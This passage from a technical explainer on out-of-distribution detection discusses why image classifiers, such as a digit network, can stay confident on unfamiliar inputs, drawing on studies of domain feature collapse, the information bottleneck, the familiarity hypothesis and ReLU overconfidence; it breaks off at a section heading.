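He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, extend the analysis to ReLU networks of any depth, with biases and with all layers trained. They prove that first-layer weights for the missing dimensions keep their initial values, or decay towards zero with suitable L2 regularisation. They also prove that when an input leaves the subspace of the training data, the average squared change in the output is at most a quantity that depends on the first two layers, including the untrained weights, multiplied by the squared norm of every later weight matrix. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Three later matrices with a norm of 2 would multiply the bound by 64.

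He and colleagues note that the bound is far from tight, so a large bound does not prove that the output will change much. They also point out that later layers trained on data without noise cannot learn to remove the random signal, even if they are narrower. These layers may still discard some of it by accident. In a regression experiment with three informative inputs and two that were always zero in training, the average squared change in output grew with the square of the untrained weights and the square of the distance from the training data, as the bound implies.

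MNIST has directions of this kind even without colour, because the corner pixels are black in all the images. A digit classifier trained by He and colleagues reached 98.14% accuracy. They also found the direction in which MNIST images vary least. The variance in the most variable direction was about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as large. When they altered the first layer's weights along the least variable direction, the output for an image of a 2 changed only if they also moved the image in that direction. An error in the weights along that direction would not affect the test accuracy, because the test digits hardly vary in that direction either.

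### Noise as a remedy

Training can adjust the weights for a missing dimension if the training inputs vary in it. He et al. therefore study the effect of adding random noise in the missing dimensions while keeping the labels the same. The network then has to give the same answer at different distances from the original subspace, which pushes its sensitivity to those dimensions towards zero.

This requires a lot of data, especially when the noise is weak. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N the number of training examples, the squared change in a linear network's output is proportional to 1/(σ²N), so reducing the change tenfold in these squared terms takes ten times as many examples. For ReLU networks, He and colleagues measured a decline closer to 1/(σ²N^β), with β between 0.33 and 0.46. If β is 0.4, the same reduction takes about 316 times as many examples. Training can also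 be slow, because the time to learn these weights in linear networks grows as 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples the time.

Noise also reduces accuracy when developers don't know which dimensions are missing, because they then have to add it to every dimension, including those that determine the label. Too much noise makes the digits harder to read. He and colleagues found a similar trade-off with weight decay, which made the output more stable outside the subspace but increased both training and test error.

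Developers know in advance which colour dimensions gray training images lack, so they can colour the digits at random and keep their labels. The network then learns to classify a red 7 as a 7. It does this by learning to ignore chroma, so the training also weakens any random signal that might have shown that the 7 was red.

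## What the hidden layers discard

Later hidden layers can still discard colour that gets through the first layer, along with anything else that all ten digits share, such as the black corners of their images. Suppose one hidden unit measures how dark the corners are. Its value is the same for a 7 as for a 1, so it only adds a constant to each logit, which the biases could add instead. The network can therefore drop or keep this unit without raising the loss. If it keeps the unit, a detector could use it to pick out photographs of dogs, because those photographs rarely have black corners and would usually give the unit an unusual value.

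### Mutual information and minimal representations

Information theory gives a way to state how much a layer keeps. The entropy H of a quantity is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. If the ten digits are equally common, the entropy of the label is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

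I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a|b)

A digit's parity and its label share 1 bit of information, because learning that the digit is odd narrows ten equally likely labels to five and reduces the uncertainty from 3.32 bits to 2.32. Independent quantities share no information, because learning one does not reduce the uncertainty about the other.

Let z be the activations of a hidden layer for the image x, and y the correct label. The representation z is sufficient if, once z is known, the image gives no further information about the label: I(x; y|z) = 0. The full image is always sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient representation, so it contains only the information needed to predict the label. When every image has one certain label, the label itself is minimal and sufficient, with an entropy of 3.32 bits. If half the writers used thick pens,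 whichever digit they were writing, a representation that records both the digit and the pen is also sufficient, but it takes 4.32 bits and is not minimal, because the pen cannot be computed from the label.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that supervised training on a single domain (kind of image), such as X-rays or satellite pictures, inevitably removes the information that distinguishes that domain from others. In their example, a model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores his colour.

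Their theorem assumes that an image consists of two independent parts. The class features x_y determine the label, and the domain features x_d determine the domain, which is the same for all training images. The representation z is a fixed function of the image and is sufficient for the label. Finally, training minimises the information-bottleneck loss

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term penalises all the information z retains about the image, the second rewards what it retains about the label, and β sets the balance between them. The theorem shows that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation contains no information about the domain features.

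The proof compares the sufficient representations with one another. They all have the same I(z; y), so only the first term of the loss can differ, and because z is a fixed function of the image, that term equals H(z). A representation that depends only on domain features cannot identify the label. One that depends on both kinds of feature can, but it needs more entropy than necessary. In short,

H(z) ≥ H(y) + I(x_d; z)

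because the domain features are independent of the class features, so information about them takes up additional bits. The smallest possible value is H(y), and a representation can reach it only if I(x_d; z) is zero. In the pen example, recording the thickness would raise the loss by 1 bit.

The algebra is correct, but it reveals little about how a network handles colour. Mutual information is an average over the training distribution, where the gray digits all have zero chroma. A constant has no entropy, so it cannot share information with anything. I(chroma; z) is therefore zero on the training data for every network, whether or not the network would preserve the colour of a red 7. A network that copies all 2,352 input numbers into its hidden layer would preserve the colour exactly, while one with equal weights for the three channels would lose it. Yang and colleagues restrict their proofs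 to variables with more than zero entropy, so their theorem does not cover constant chroma.

The theorem is more informative about features that vary in training without affecting the label, such as pen thickness, though it covers only the values that occur in training. A network might give identical activations for thin and thick pens but very different ones for a stroke that fills half the frame.

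Detection depends on a different quantity, the mutual information between z and the source of the image, measured over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. If half the mixture is digits and half is dogs, a representation that separates them perfectly has 1 bit of this information. Training uses only the digits, so minimising L does not determine how much of that bit z retains.

### Whether ordinary training compresses

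Unlike the information-bottleneck loss, cross-entropy rewards a representation only for predicting the label and has no term for compression, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out. Compression would have to be a side effect of gradient descent, and researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether this happens.

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that training has two phases. The hidden layers first gain information about the input, then lose some of it during a much longer compression phase. Saxe et al. (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, disputed that this happens in general. They found a compression phase with activation functions such as tanh, which flattens at both ends and so maps many different inputs to values near −1 or 1. They did not find one with ReLU, which does not flatten for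 positive inputs.

Part of the dispute is about how to measure mutual information. If a network has no randomness and its activations can take any real value, their true mutual information with a continuous input is usually infinite. Researchers get a finite number by adding noise or sorting the activations into bins, and the result can depend on that choice. A later version of the abstract attributes the two-phase theory's claims to such assumptions. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly.

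Later experiments have not settled whether hidden layers compress their input. Of the studies covered by Bernhard Geiger's 2020 review, six observed compression, six did not and nine had mixed results, according to *Information Bottleneck*. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Geiger concluded compression is more likely to be absent. However, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a study that found a compression phase on MNIST in both fully connected and convolutional networks. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the results as inconsistent.

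One finding of Saxe et al. nevertheless supports a weaker form of the collapse argument. When some of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed that part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. A digit network may therefore lose much of the information it receives about pen thickness, but the finding does not imply the complete loss described in the theorem.

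Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and use Fano's inequality to cover partial compression. For an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, the inequality is

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where e is the detector's error rate and I is the information in z about which source an image came from. With 0.5 bits, any detector must be wrong at least 11% of the time, and with 0.1 bits at least 32%. Good detection therefore proves that the representation contains the information. Poor detection does not prove that the information is missing, because the detection score may fail to use it. Yang and colleagues say as much: their experiments do not measure the mutual information directly or prove that it is zero.

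### Tests on eleven datasets

Yang and colleagues assembled 11 datasets that each contain one kind of image: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite pictures, clothing, food, garbage, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each dataset, they held out a random third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five random selections. The held-out classes served as in-domain OOD data. For example, satellite pictures of forests were OOD for a network trained on satellite pictures of housing and industry. The out-of-domain data came from eight other collections, including MNIST, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

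They trained three kinds of network. The first was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then trained further on the new dataset with cross-entropy. The second was DINOv2, pretrained without labels on a large and varied image collection and also trained further with cross-entropy. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

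The table gives the average FPR@95 in percent, first for in-domain and then for out-of-domain images. The averages exclude the rock dataset. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features normally vary. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far they lie from the features of similar training images.

| Detection score | ResNet-50 | DINOv2, trained further | ResNet-50, contrastive |
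|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 61.8 / 38.9 | 65.4 / 43.0 | not applicable |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 / 16.2 | 62.5 / 18.5 | 62.3 / 34.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 / 25.8 | 61.9 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 32.9 |
| Filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3 / 2.5 | 65.2 / 3.2 | 63.8 / 3.2 |

A score with no information about the domain would accept about 95% of the unfamiliar images, the same share as of the familiar ones. The averages for out-of-domain images are far below that. They are also lower than the averages for new classes from the same domain, so images from another domain were usually easier to detect. Accepting 39% is still a poor result for a system that is supposed to tell satellite pictures from handwritten digits.

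The colon-tissue ResNet's results depended heavily on which unfamiliar data it was given. Using confidence, it accepted 96.1% of texture images, as many as an uninformative score would accept, but only 3.3% of chest X-rays. It accepted 38.2% of MNIST digits and an average of 53.0% across all eight collections. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the MNIST figure, which the detailed results contradict.

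Yang and colleagues use the chest X-rays to argue that the failure also affects closely related domains, since a medical system might receive an X-ray by mistake. The 41.0% they quote comes from ReAct, a score that caps unusually large activations. Plain confidence did much better on the same X-rays, so the high figure is due more to the choice of score than to anything missing from the network.

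For the ResNets trained with cross-entropy, replacing confidence with the Mahalanobis score also reduced the average out-of-domain figure from 38.9% to 16.2%, and the average on kidney tissue from 76.6% to 3.8%. The networks were the same, so their hidden layers must have contained information about the domain that confidence did not reflect.

Comparing DINOv2 before and after further training gives better evidence that training removes domain information. With its original weights frozen, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 0.9% of out-of-domain images on average. After training on a single domain, the same score accepted 25.4%. The rate started at zero for both butterflies and colon tissue, but rose to 48.7% for butterflies and only 1.6% for colon tissue. A theorem that predicts complete loss of domain information for every dataset does not explain this difference.

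The closest case to the digit network is FashionMNIST, a dataset of 70,000 gray clothing images in ten classes. When confidence was used to detect out-of-domain images, the ResNet still accepted 19.7% of them and the DINOv2 network accepted 52.2%. Two networks trained on the same gray images can therefore differ greatly in how well their confidence detects other kinds of image. Both had first learned from colour photographs, however, so these results do not show what a network trained only on gray images would do.

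### A filter with frozen features

If training on one domain damages the features that distinguish it from others, a separate network that never had this training can check the domain first. Yang and colleagues test this with a frozen copy of DINOv2:

1. Compute the frozen network's features for all training images and for the new image.
2. Measure the distance from the new image to its 50th-nearest training image.
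3. Reject the image if this distance exceeds the threshold that 99% of training images stay below.
4. Pass the remaining images to an ordinary detection score computed from the trained classifier.

With nearest neighbours as the second score, the average out-of-domain FPR@95 fell to between 2.5% and 3.2%, depending on the network, while the in-domain figures changed little. However, the filter also rejects about 1% of ordinary familiar images.

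DINOv2 may have seen images like those in the test collections during training, which would make the task easier. Yang and colleagues added the chest X-rays partly to address this concern, and the frozen features separated them from colon tissue almost perfectly. The developers also tuned the detectors on validation images from Tiny ImageNet, one of the eight test collections, so the tuning used some knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

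The filter worked poorly on the rock dataset, where it let through 52.5% of out-of-domain images with the ResNet. Some of the training images are close-ups of minerals, but others show whole landscapes, and one labelled as marble shows a kitchen countertop. Images like these lie far from their neighbours and raise the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. Lowering the threshold so that it accepts 98% of training images reduced the share let through to 27.9%. The frozen features were a smaller part of the problem, since when Yang and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour distance directly as a detection score, it accepted only 6.6% of out-of-domain images for the same dataset.

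Frozen features have the opposite weakness of often accepting new classes within a familiar domain. On their own, they accepted 79.7% of images from new classes, while the trained ResNet's confidence accepted 61.8%. For new butterfly species, they accepted 93.0%, close to the 95% that a score without information would accept, while the ResNet's confidence accepted 50.7%. A network that has learned to recognise butterflies in general may not separate one species from another. Similarly, if a digit classifier had learned only the digits 0 to 6, a filter of this kind could reject the dog and still accept an 8.

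### Familiar features and new ones

The familiarity hypothesis, which Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed in 2022, is the clearest account of how the remaining features respond to a new object. According to this hypothesis, classifier scores detect new objects mainly because familiar features are absent, not because any feature responds to what is new. A photograph of a dog activates few of the features that indicate pen strokes, so a digit classifier's ten logits all tend to be lower than they are for a digit. The largest logit can then serve as a detection score even if no feature responds to fur.

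Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An image from these classes raised about ten features above an activation of 1, while an image from the other four classes raised only about six. They then trained a network on photographs from eight classes, including dogs and trains, and blurred the main object in each photograph to see which features depended on it. Features that weakened when the object was blurred were presence features, meaning that they indicated the object was there. For the new-class image with the lowest score, the largest logit was about 7.5 below normal, and presence features that normally raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of that shortfall. Across all 857 images from new classes, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

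If the hypothesis is right, hiding a familiar object should also make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects but not the new ones, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, though the detector was already weak without the blurring. They also trained a network on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes alongside the ten familiar ones, expecting it to learn more specific features. The AUROC for ten new classes rose from 76% to 89%.

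The digit network can therefore fail in two ways. The red 7 has all the strokes of a gray 7, so its logits may stay high regardless of its colour. If an image shows a handwritten 7 beside a dog, the 7 can produce a high logit on its own, so the network doesn't detect the dog.

A classifier can also give high confidence to a new category that resembles its training classes, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. For a digit classifier, a handwritten letter Z would be an example, because it shares strokes with a 2 and a 7. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) identifies the complementary problem that detectors using only familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of new ones.

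Units that respond to one class often also respond to the absence of features from closely related classes. *What is Missing?* (2026) inserted small patches into images and measured how much the activations fell. Random patches made the images slightly unusual but had little effect on the activations. Patches chosen for their low activation strongly suppressed many units. A low activation can therefore mean that a familiar pattern is missing or that a competing one is present. The competing patterns still come from classes in the training data, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

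Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) challenge this view more directly in *COSTARR*, arguing that hidden features do register new content but that the last layer suppresses it. For any one class, many of the weights that multiply the features are close to zero, so an unfamiliar image can strongly activate a feature and barely change that class's logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for familiar images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to it, although the features before the multiplication were visibly different between the two groups.

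Their detection score, COSTARR, compares the raw and weighted features with their averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled largest logit. For the same ImageNet class, it averaged 0.65 on familiar images and 0.37 on unfamiliar ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on five networks trained on ImageNet, using a threshold chosen beforehand on other data. They counted a decision as correct if the system labelled a familiar image correctly or rejected an unfamiliar one. With unfamiliar images from NINCO, a collection designed not to overlap with ImageNet's classes, COSTARR made the correct decision 69.3% of the time with a ResNet-50, compared with 67.5% for confidence. With Hiera-H, a newer and larger network, the figures were 78.8% and 74.4%.

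How much the suppressed features contribute depends on the network. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested versions that used only one of the two sets of features and chose the class by similarity rather than from the logits. On a combined measure of labelling and rejection, the ResNet-50 scored 0.68 with the raw features and 0.37 with the weighted ones, but Hiera-H scored 0.81 with either. The ResNet-50's score of 0.37 may partly come from wrong labels for familiar images, because the logits were not used to choose the class.

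New objects do not always produce weaker features overall. Dietterich and Guyer cited several studies in which the feature vector was shorter for new classes, but an earlier method called PostMax relies on it being longer. Rabinowitz and colleagues found no consistent pattern across networks and classes. Treating short feature vectors as a sign of unfamiliar images would therefore fail for some networks, even where the vector's direction still separates familiar from unfamiliar images. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still uses small logits as a sign of unfamiliar objects, but combines them with a separate estimate of the image's density.

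## How confident the output is on unfamiliar data

A common claim is that a classifier's output probabilities peak in the same place for very different datasets. One can check this by plotting a histogram of the classifier's confidence (its highest output probability) on each image in a dataset, with the share of images on the vertical axis. For a digit network, confidence ranges from 10%, when all ten labels are equally probable, to 100%. If the claim is true, the histograms for digits, letters, photographs and random noise should all peak near 100%.

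### High averages and useful rankings

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported their digit network's average confidence on four kinds of unfamiliar image: 92% for notMNIST (letters in printed typefaces), 91% for Gaussian noise, 87% for gray CIFAR-10 photographs and 86% for Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets). These averages are high and close together, which is consistent with the claim. Yet confidence separated these sets from MNIST digits with AUROCs of 85%, 90%, 95% and 96% respectively.

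Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Suppose five digits get 99.99%, 99.98%, 99.9%, 99.5% and 96%, while five photographs get 99%, 97%, 92%, 82% and 65%. The photographs average 87%, but the digit has the higher confidence in 23 of the 25 digit-photograph pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. On an axis from 10% to 100%, the two peaks would be hard to tell apart. The difference is clearer in odds, since 99.99% is 9,999 to 1 and 97% is about 32 to 1.

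An average is therefore hard to interpret without the network's confidence on familiar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks both gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 77%, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network chooses among 100 classes and misclassifies a fifth of its test images, so it probably gives more of them low confidence than the CIFAR-10 network does.

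Later measurements on MNIST contradict the claim more directly. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) both used convolutional LeNets. The table compares the LeNets' average confidences with those of Hendrycks and Gimpel's fully connected network.

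| Images | Fully connected, 2016 | LeNet, 2018 | LeNet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | not reported | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten letters or characters | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | not tested | 65% | 59% |
| Gray CIFAR-10 photographs | 87% | 49% | 41% |
| Uniform noise | 83% | not tested | 27% |

The LeNets' averages fall as the images look less like handwriting. The networks differ in layer type, activation function and training, and none of the three papers isolates the effect of these differences. Hein and colleagues used weight decay throughout because it is known to reduce overconfidence.

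A low average confidence does not rule out confident mistakes. With ten classes, confidence cannot fall below 10%, so an average of 41% still allows up to 35% of the photographs to exceed 99%. In Hein and colleagues' test, few of the photographs did. At a confidence threshold that 95% of the digits passed, only 0.3% of the gray photographs passed, although 37% of the letters did.

The claim is much closer to true for some other networks. Tang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST, and its average confidence was 97% on FashionMNIST test images, 91% on gray photographs, 94% on textures and 92% on noise. Their CIFAR-100 network had higher average confidence on noise (92%) than on CIFAR-100 test photographs (83%).

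A network can also be much less confident on unfamiliar images on average and still separate them poorly from familiar ones. Tang and colleagues' ImageNet network had an average confidence of 80% on familiar images and only 36% to 48% on five unfamiliar sets. Its FPR@95 was still between 53% and 72%, because the threshold had to be low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images, including some with low confidence. In the same paper's CIFAR networks, training on synthetic outliers moved the unfamiliar images towards lower confidence, so the peak of their histogram can move even when the architecture and dataset stay the same.

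### Why confidence can approach 100% far from the data

Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as one moves away from the training data in almost any direction. As long as no ReLU unit switches between passing on its input and outputting zero, every layer computes weighted sums plus constants, and so does the whole network. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are

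zₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

where the vector vₖ and the number aₖ are fixed for that region.

Multiplying an image x by a growing number α moves the input αx outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. The logit with the largest vₖ · x outgrows the others, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

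The proof assumes that no two classes have the same vector vₖ within a region. If two did, their logits would differ by a fixed amount throughout that region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match almost unimaginable for a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

For example, suppose that in the last region the logit for 7 is 0.5α + 1 and the logit for 1 is 0.3α + 2, and ignore the other classes. The first logit minus the second is 0.2α − 1. At α = 1, the network predicts a 1 with 69% confidence. The two labels tie at α = 5, after which the network predicts a 7, with 73% confidence at α = 10 and 99.3% at α = 30. At α = 100, the confidence is within six billionths of 1. Dividing both logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, would only delay the increase.

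ReLU networks are confident far from the training data because their outputs grow linearly, not because of the softmax. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²) centred on the training inputs xₗ. Far from all the training inputs, these terms approach zero, so the predicted class probabilities become nearly equal. If γ is 1 and the weights for any two classes differ by at most 100 in total, every probability in a ten-class network is within one percentage point of 10% when the input is at least 2.64 units from the nearest training input.

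Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each image to a standard mean and variance, also prevents the logits from growing without limit. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the later layers receive only bounded inputs. Batch normalisation may not help, because it limits the logits of training images but not those of arbitrarily distant ones. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. If the largest logit exceeds each of nine others by 12, the confidence is 99.99%.

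### What the limit on pixel values changes

The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values are limited. Moving an image outwards along its ray means multiplying its pixel values by a number above 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result is not a valid image if the original already contains a white pixel, as a digit with solid ink does.

The limit on pixel values matters a great deal in Rashid and colleagues' results. A standard MNIST network accepted 100% of random images multiplied by 10,000, at the threshold that accepts 95% of the digits. The same kind of network accepted only 10.9% of images on average across six sets with ordinary pixel values (clothing, letters, Japanese characters, gray photographs and two kinds of noise). The corresponding average for a standard FashionMNIST network was 70.6%, so limiting pixel values does not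 guarantee good detection.

Networks can also assign very high confidence to valid images of noise. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the pixels to the valid range, which for a factor of 1.5 turns about a third of them white. The MNIST network still labelled 98.7% of the resulting high-contrast static images as digits with over 95% confidence.

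A deliberate search can find unfamiliar images that get high confidence even when ordinary noise does not. The same network's confidence on smoothed noise averaged 46%, with an AUROC of 99.8%. Hein and colleagues then adjusted each pixel by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence. The average rose to 100% and the AUROC fell to 3.1%, which means confidence was almost always higher on the adjusted noise than on familiar images.

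### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As images became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a single prediction. This was close to the "optimal constant solution", the prediction that gives the lowest average training loss when the network ignores its input. With cross-entropy loss, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. For MNIST, this is roughly 10% for every digit, so moving towards it lowers the network's confidence.

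The experiments covered eight datasets and three loss functions, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The changed inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects and reviews by new Amazon customers. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's average score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

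For the classification networks, they measured how far each prediction was from the constant prediction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With ten equally common labels, and the remaining probability split equally among the other nine, a prediction with 99% confidence has a divergence of 2.22, while one with 41% confidence has a divergence of 0.33. Predictions were closer to the constant on sets that the simple classifier could more easily separate from the training data.

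Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of unfamiliar images tend to lie outside those directions. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, setting the signal at a late layer to zero gave an output close to the optimal constant solution.

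Part of the evidence is weaker than the overall trend suggests. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, to amplify the shift. Misclassified inputs tend to have lower confidence even when they are familiar, so this selection favours the hypothesis. The study also concerns covariate shift, so its evidence applies more directly to a distorted 7 than to a dog.

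Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to mislead the classifier, the features grew larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The second exception was a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when they blurred the faces, but away from it when they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can therefore produce strong features if it contains a pattern that the network uses.

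Even if the output drifts towards the constant, a standard classifier still returns a label. Kang and colleagues set a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the standard classifier almost never did. However, they did not give the standard classifier a confidence threshold below which it would abstain. That threshold could be set at 80%, because with these rewards labelling an image is worthwhile only if the label has more than an 80% chance of being right. Even then, Hendrycks and Gimpel's network would label many gray photographs, because its average confidence on them was 87%.

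### Length and direction

The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. If an image is treated as a vector of pixel values, each logit in a ReLU network without biases equals the vector's length times a function of its direction. Hein and colleagues increase the length while keeping the direction fixed. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis limits the length to 1, and the signal shrinks when the features point in an unfamiliar direction.

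High confidence is therefore more likely when input values have no upper limit, when the unfamiliar input is a familiar one with its values scaled up, or when someone searches for patterns that the network responds to strongly. Low confidence is more likely when pixel values are limited and the image contains few of the patterns that distinguish the trained classes.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) limits the claim of diverging outputs to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, partly because softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1. A classifier's logits can still grow without limit, however, and its confidence then approaches 100%. The paper also warns that a plausible constant output may arouse less suspicion than a diverging one. This is a serious concern for a network that predicts a quantity such as age, but a digit classifier's constant prediction has a confidence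 of only about 10%, which a threshold can easily reject.

### Why confidence is partly informative

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) identify two tendencies in trained networks that help confidence separate familiar from unfamiliar images. One is the arrangement of the final layer's weights. Each class has a weight vector, and its logit depends on the length of the feature vector and the angle between the feature and weight vectors. Pearce and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. For ten classes, this puts any two weight vectors about 96 degrees apart. Trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement.

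One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the final-layer weights matters by training LeNets on three MNIST digits, with those weights either fixed in various positions or free to adjust. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but confidence was a good way to detect FashionMNIST images only when the weights were evenly spread or free to adjust.

The other tendency is that deep networks filter out patterns that do not help to distinguish the trained classes. Unfamiliar images usually produce weaker features, in unusual combinations. If r is the length of the feature vector, c is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class's weight vector and K is the number of classes, Pearce and colleagues' simplified model gives

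confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r(1/(K − 1) + c)))

With ten classes, r = 10 and c = 0.9, the confidence is 99.96%. Halving r lowers it to 94.6%, and also reducing c to 0.4 lowers it to 59%. The model assumes an ideal arrangement of weights and equal probabilities for every label except the predicted one, so it explains the tendency but does not predict the confidence for a particular image.

Pearce and colleagues tested the filtering by reducing MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and training a convolutional network on them. They then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features that resembled digits. The sample was still a tiny part of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns, and random sampling is unlikely to find the rare images that a deliberate search can.

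They argue that simple two-dimensional plots give a misleading impression of how confidence behaves. In such plots, the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to move a familiar one farther out, which is the case that Hein and colleagues' theorem covers. The network also has little to filter, because its features are simple transformations of two numbers.

In the test most relevant to the digit network, Pearce and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on MNIST digits stored as 32 by 32 colour images. The unfamiliar data were FashionMNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so three of the four sets were in real colour. Confidence separated the digits from the unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 96.3%, averaged over five training runs. A density model fitted to the features reached 99.5%, so the features contained information that the confidence did not capture. Pearce and colleagues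 attribute the 3.2-point gap to unfamiliar images that landed in regions of high confidence and to familiar but ambiguous digits that had low confidence.

Confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well for networks trained on harder datasets. Its AUROC averaged 87.7% across five networks, each trained on a different dataset, and was lowest, at 78.6%, for the CIFAR-100 network. The density model still fell short of perfect separation by 7.4 points on average, but by only 0.5 points for the MNIST network. Assuming that the density model was accurate, Pearce and colleagues attribute this gap to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of familiar ones.

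### The red 7 and the dog

If the first layer weights the three colour channels equally, a pure red 7 on a black background has the same effect as a gray 7 at one-third brightness. As a vector, this dimmer gray 7 has the same direction as the ordinary one but a third of the length. Suppose that, for an ordinary gray 7, the logit for class 7 exceeds each of the other nine by 12, which gives a confidence of 99.99%. In a ReLU network without biases, the red 7 gets the same label, but the lead falls to 4 and the confidence to 86%. If the program first stretches each image's contrast so that its brightest pixel is white, the confidence returns to 99.99%. Without stretching, the lead depends on red's share of the three channel weights. If that share is one-fifth in every first-layer unit, the lead is 2.4 and the confidence is 55%. A share of one-half gives a lead of 6 and a confidence of 98%.

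The photograph of the dog differs from a digit in both length and direction. If its 784 gray pixels are all around 0.5, its length is about 14, compared with roughly 9 for a typical MNIST digit, which is mostly black. The greater length tends to raise the logits, while the unfamiliar direction tends to weaken the features. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the network, given the average confidences of 87%, 49% and 41% for gray photographs. A three-channel network also receives the photograph's colour, and Pearce and colleagues' result suggests that it would usually give the dog lower confidence than a digit. Individual photographs can still be exceptions. A digit network labelled Dupont's chicken a 5 with 99.9% confidence, which is compatible with all three averages.

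## Detection scores computed from a trained classifier

In Pearce and colleagues' digit network, the features separated digits from unfamiliar images better than confidence did, so confidence does not capture all of the network's information. Researchers have since proposed dozens of other detection scores. Most are post-hoc, meaning a developer can compute them from a trained network without retraining it.

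### The main scores

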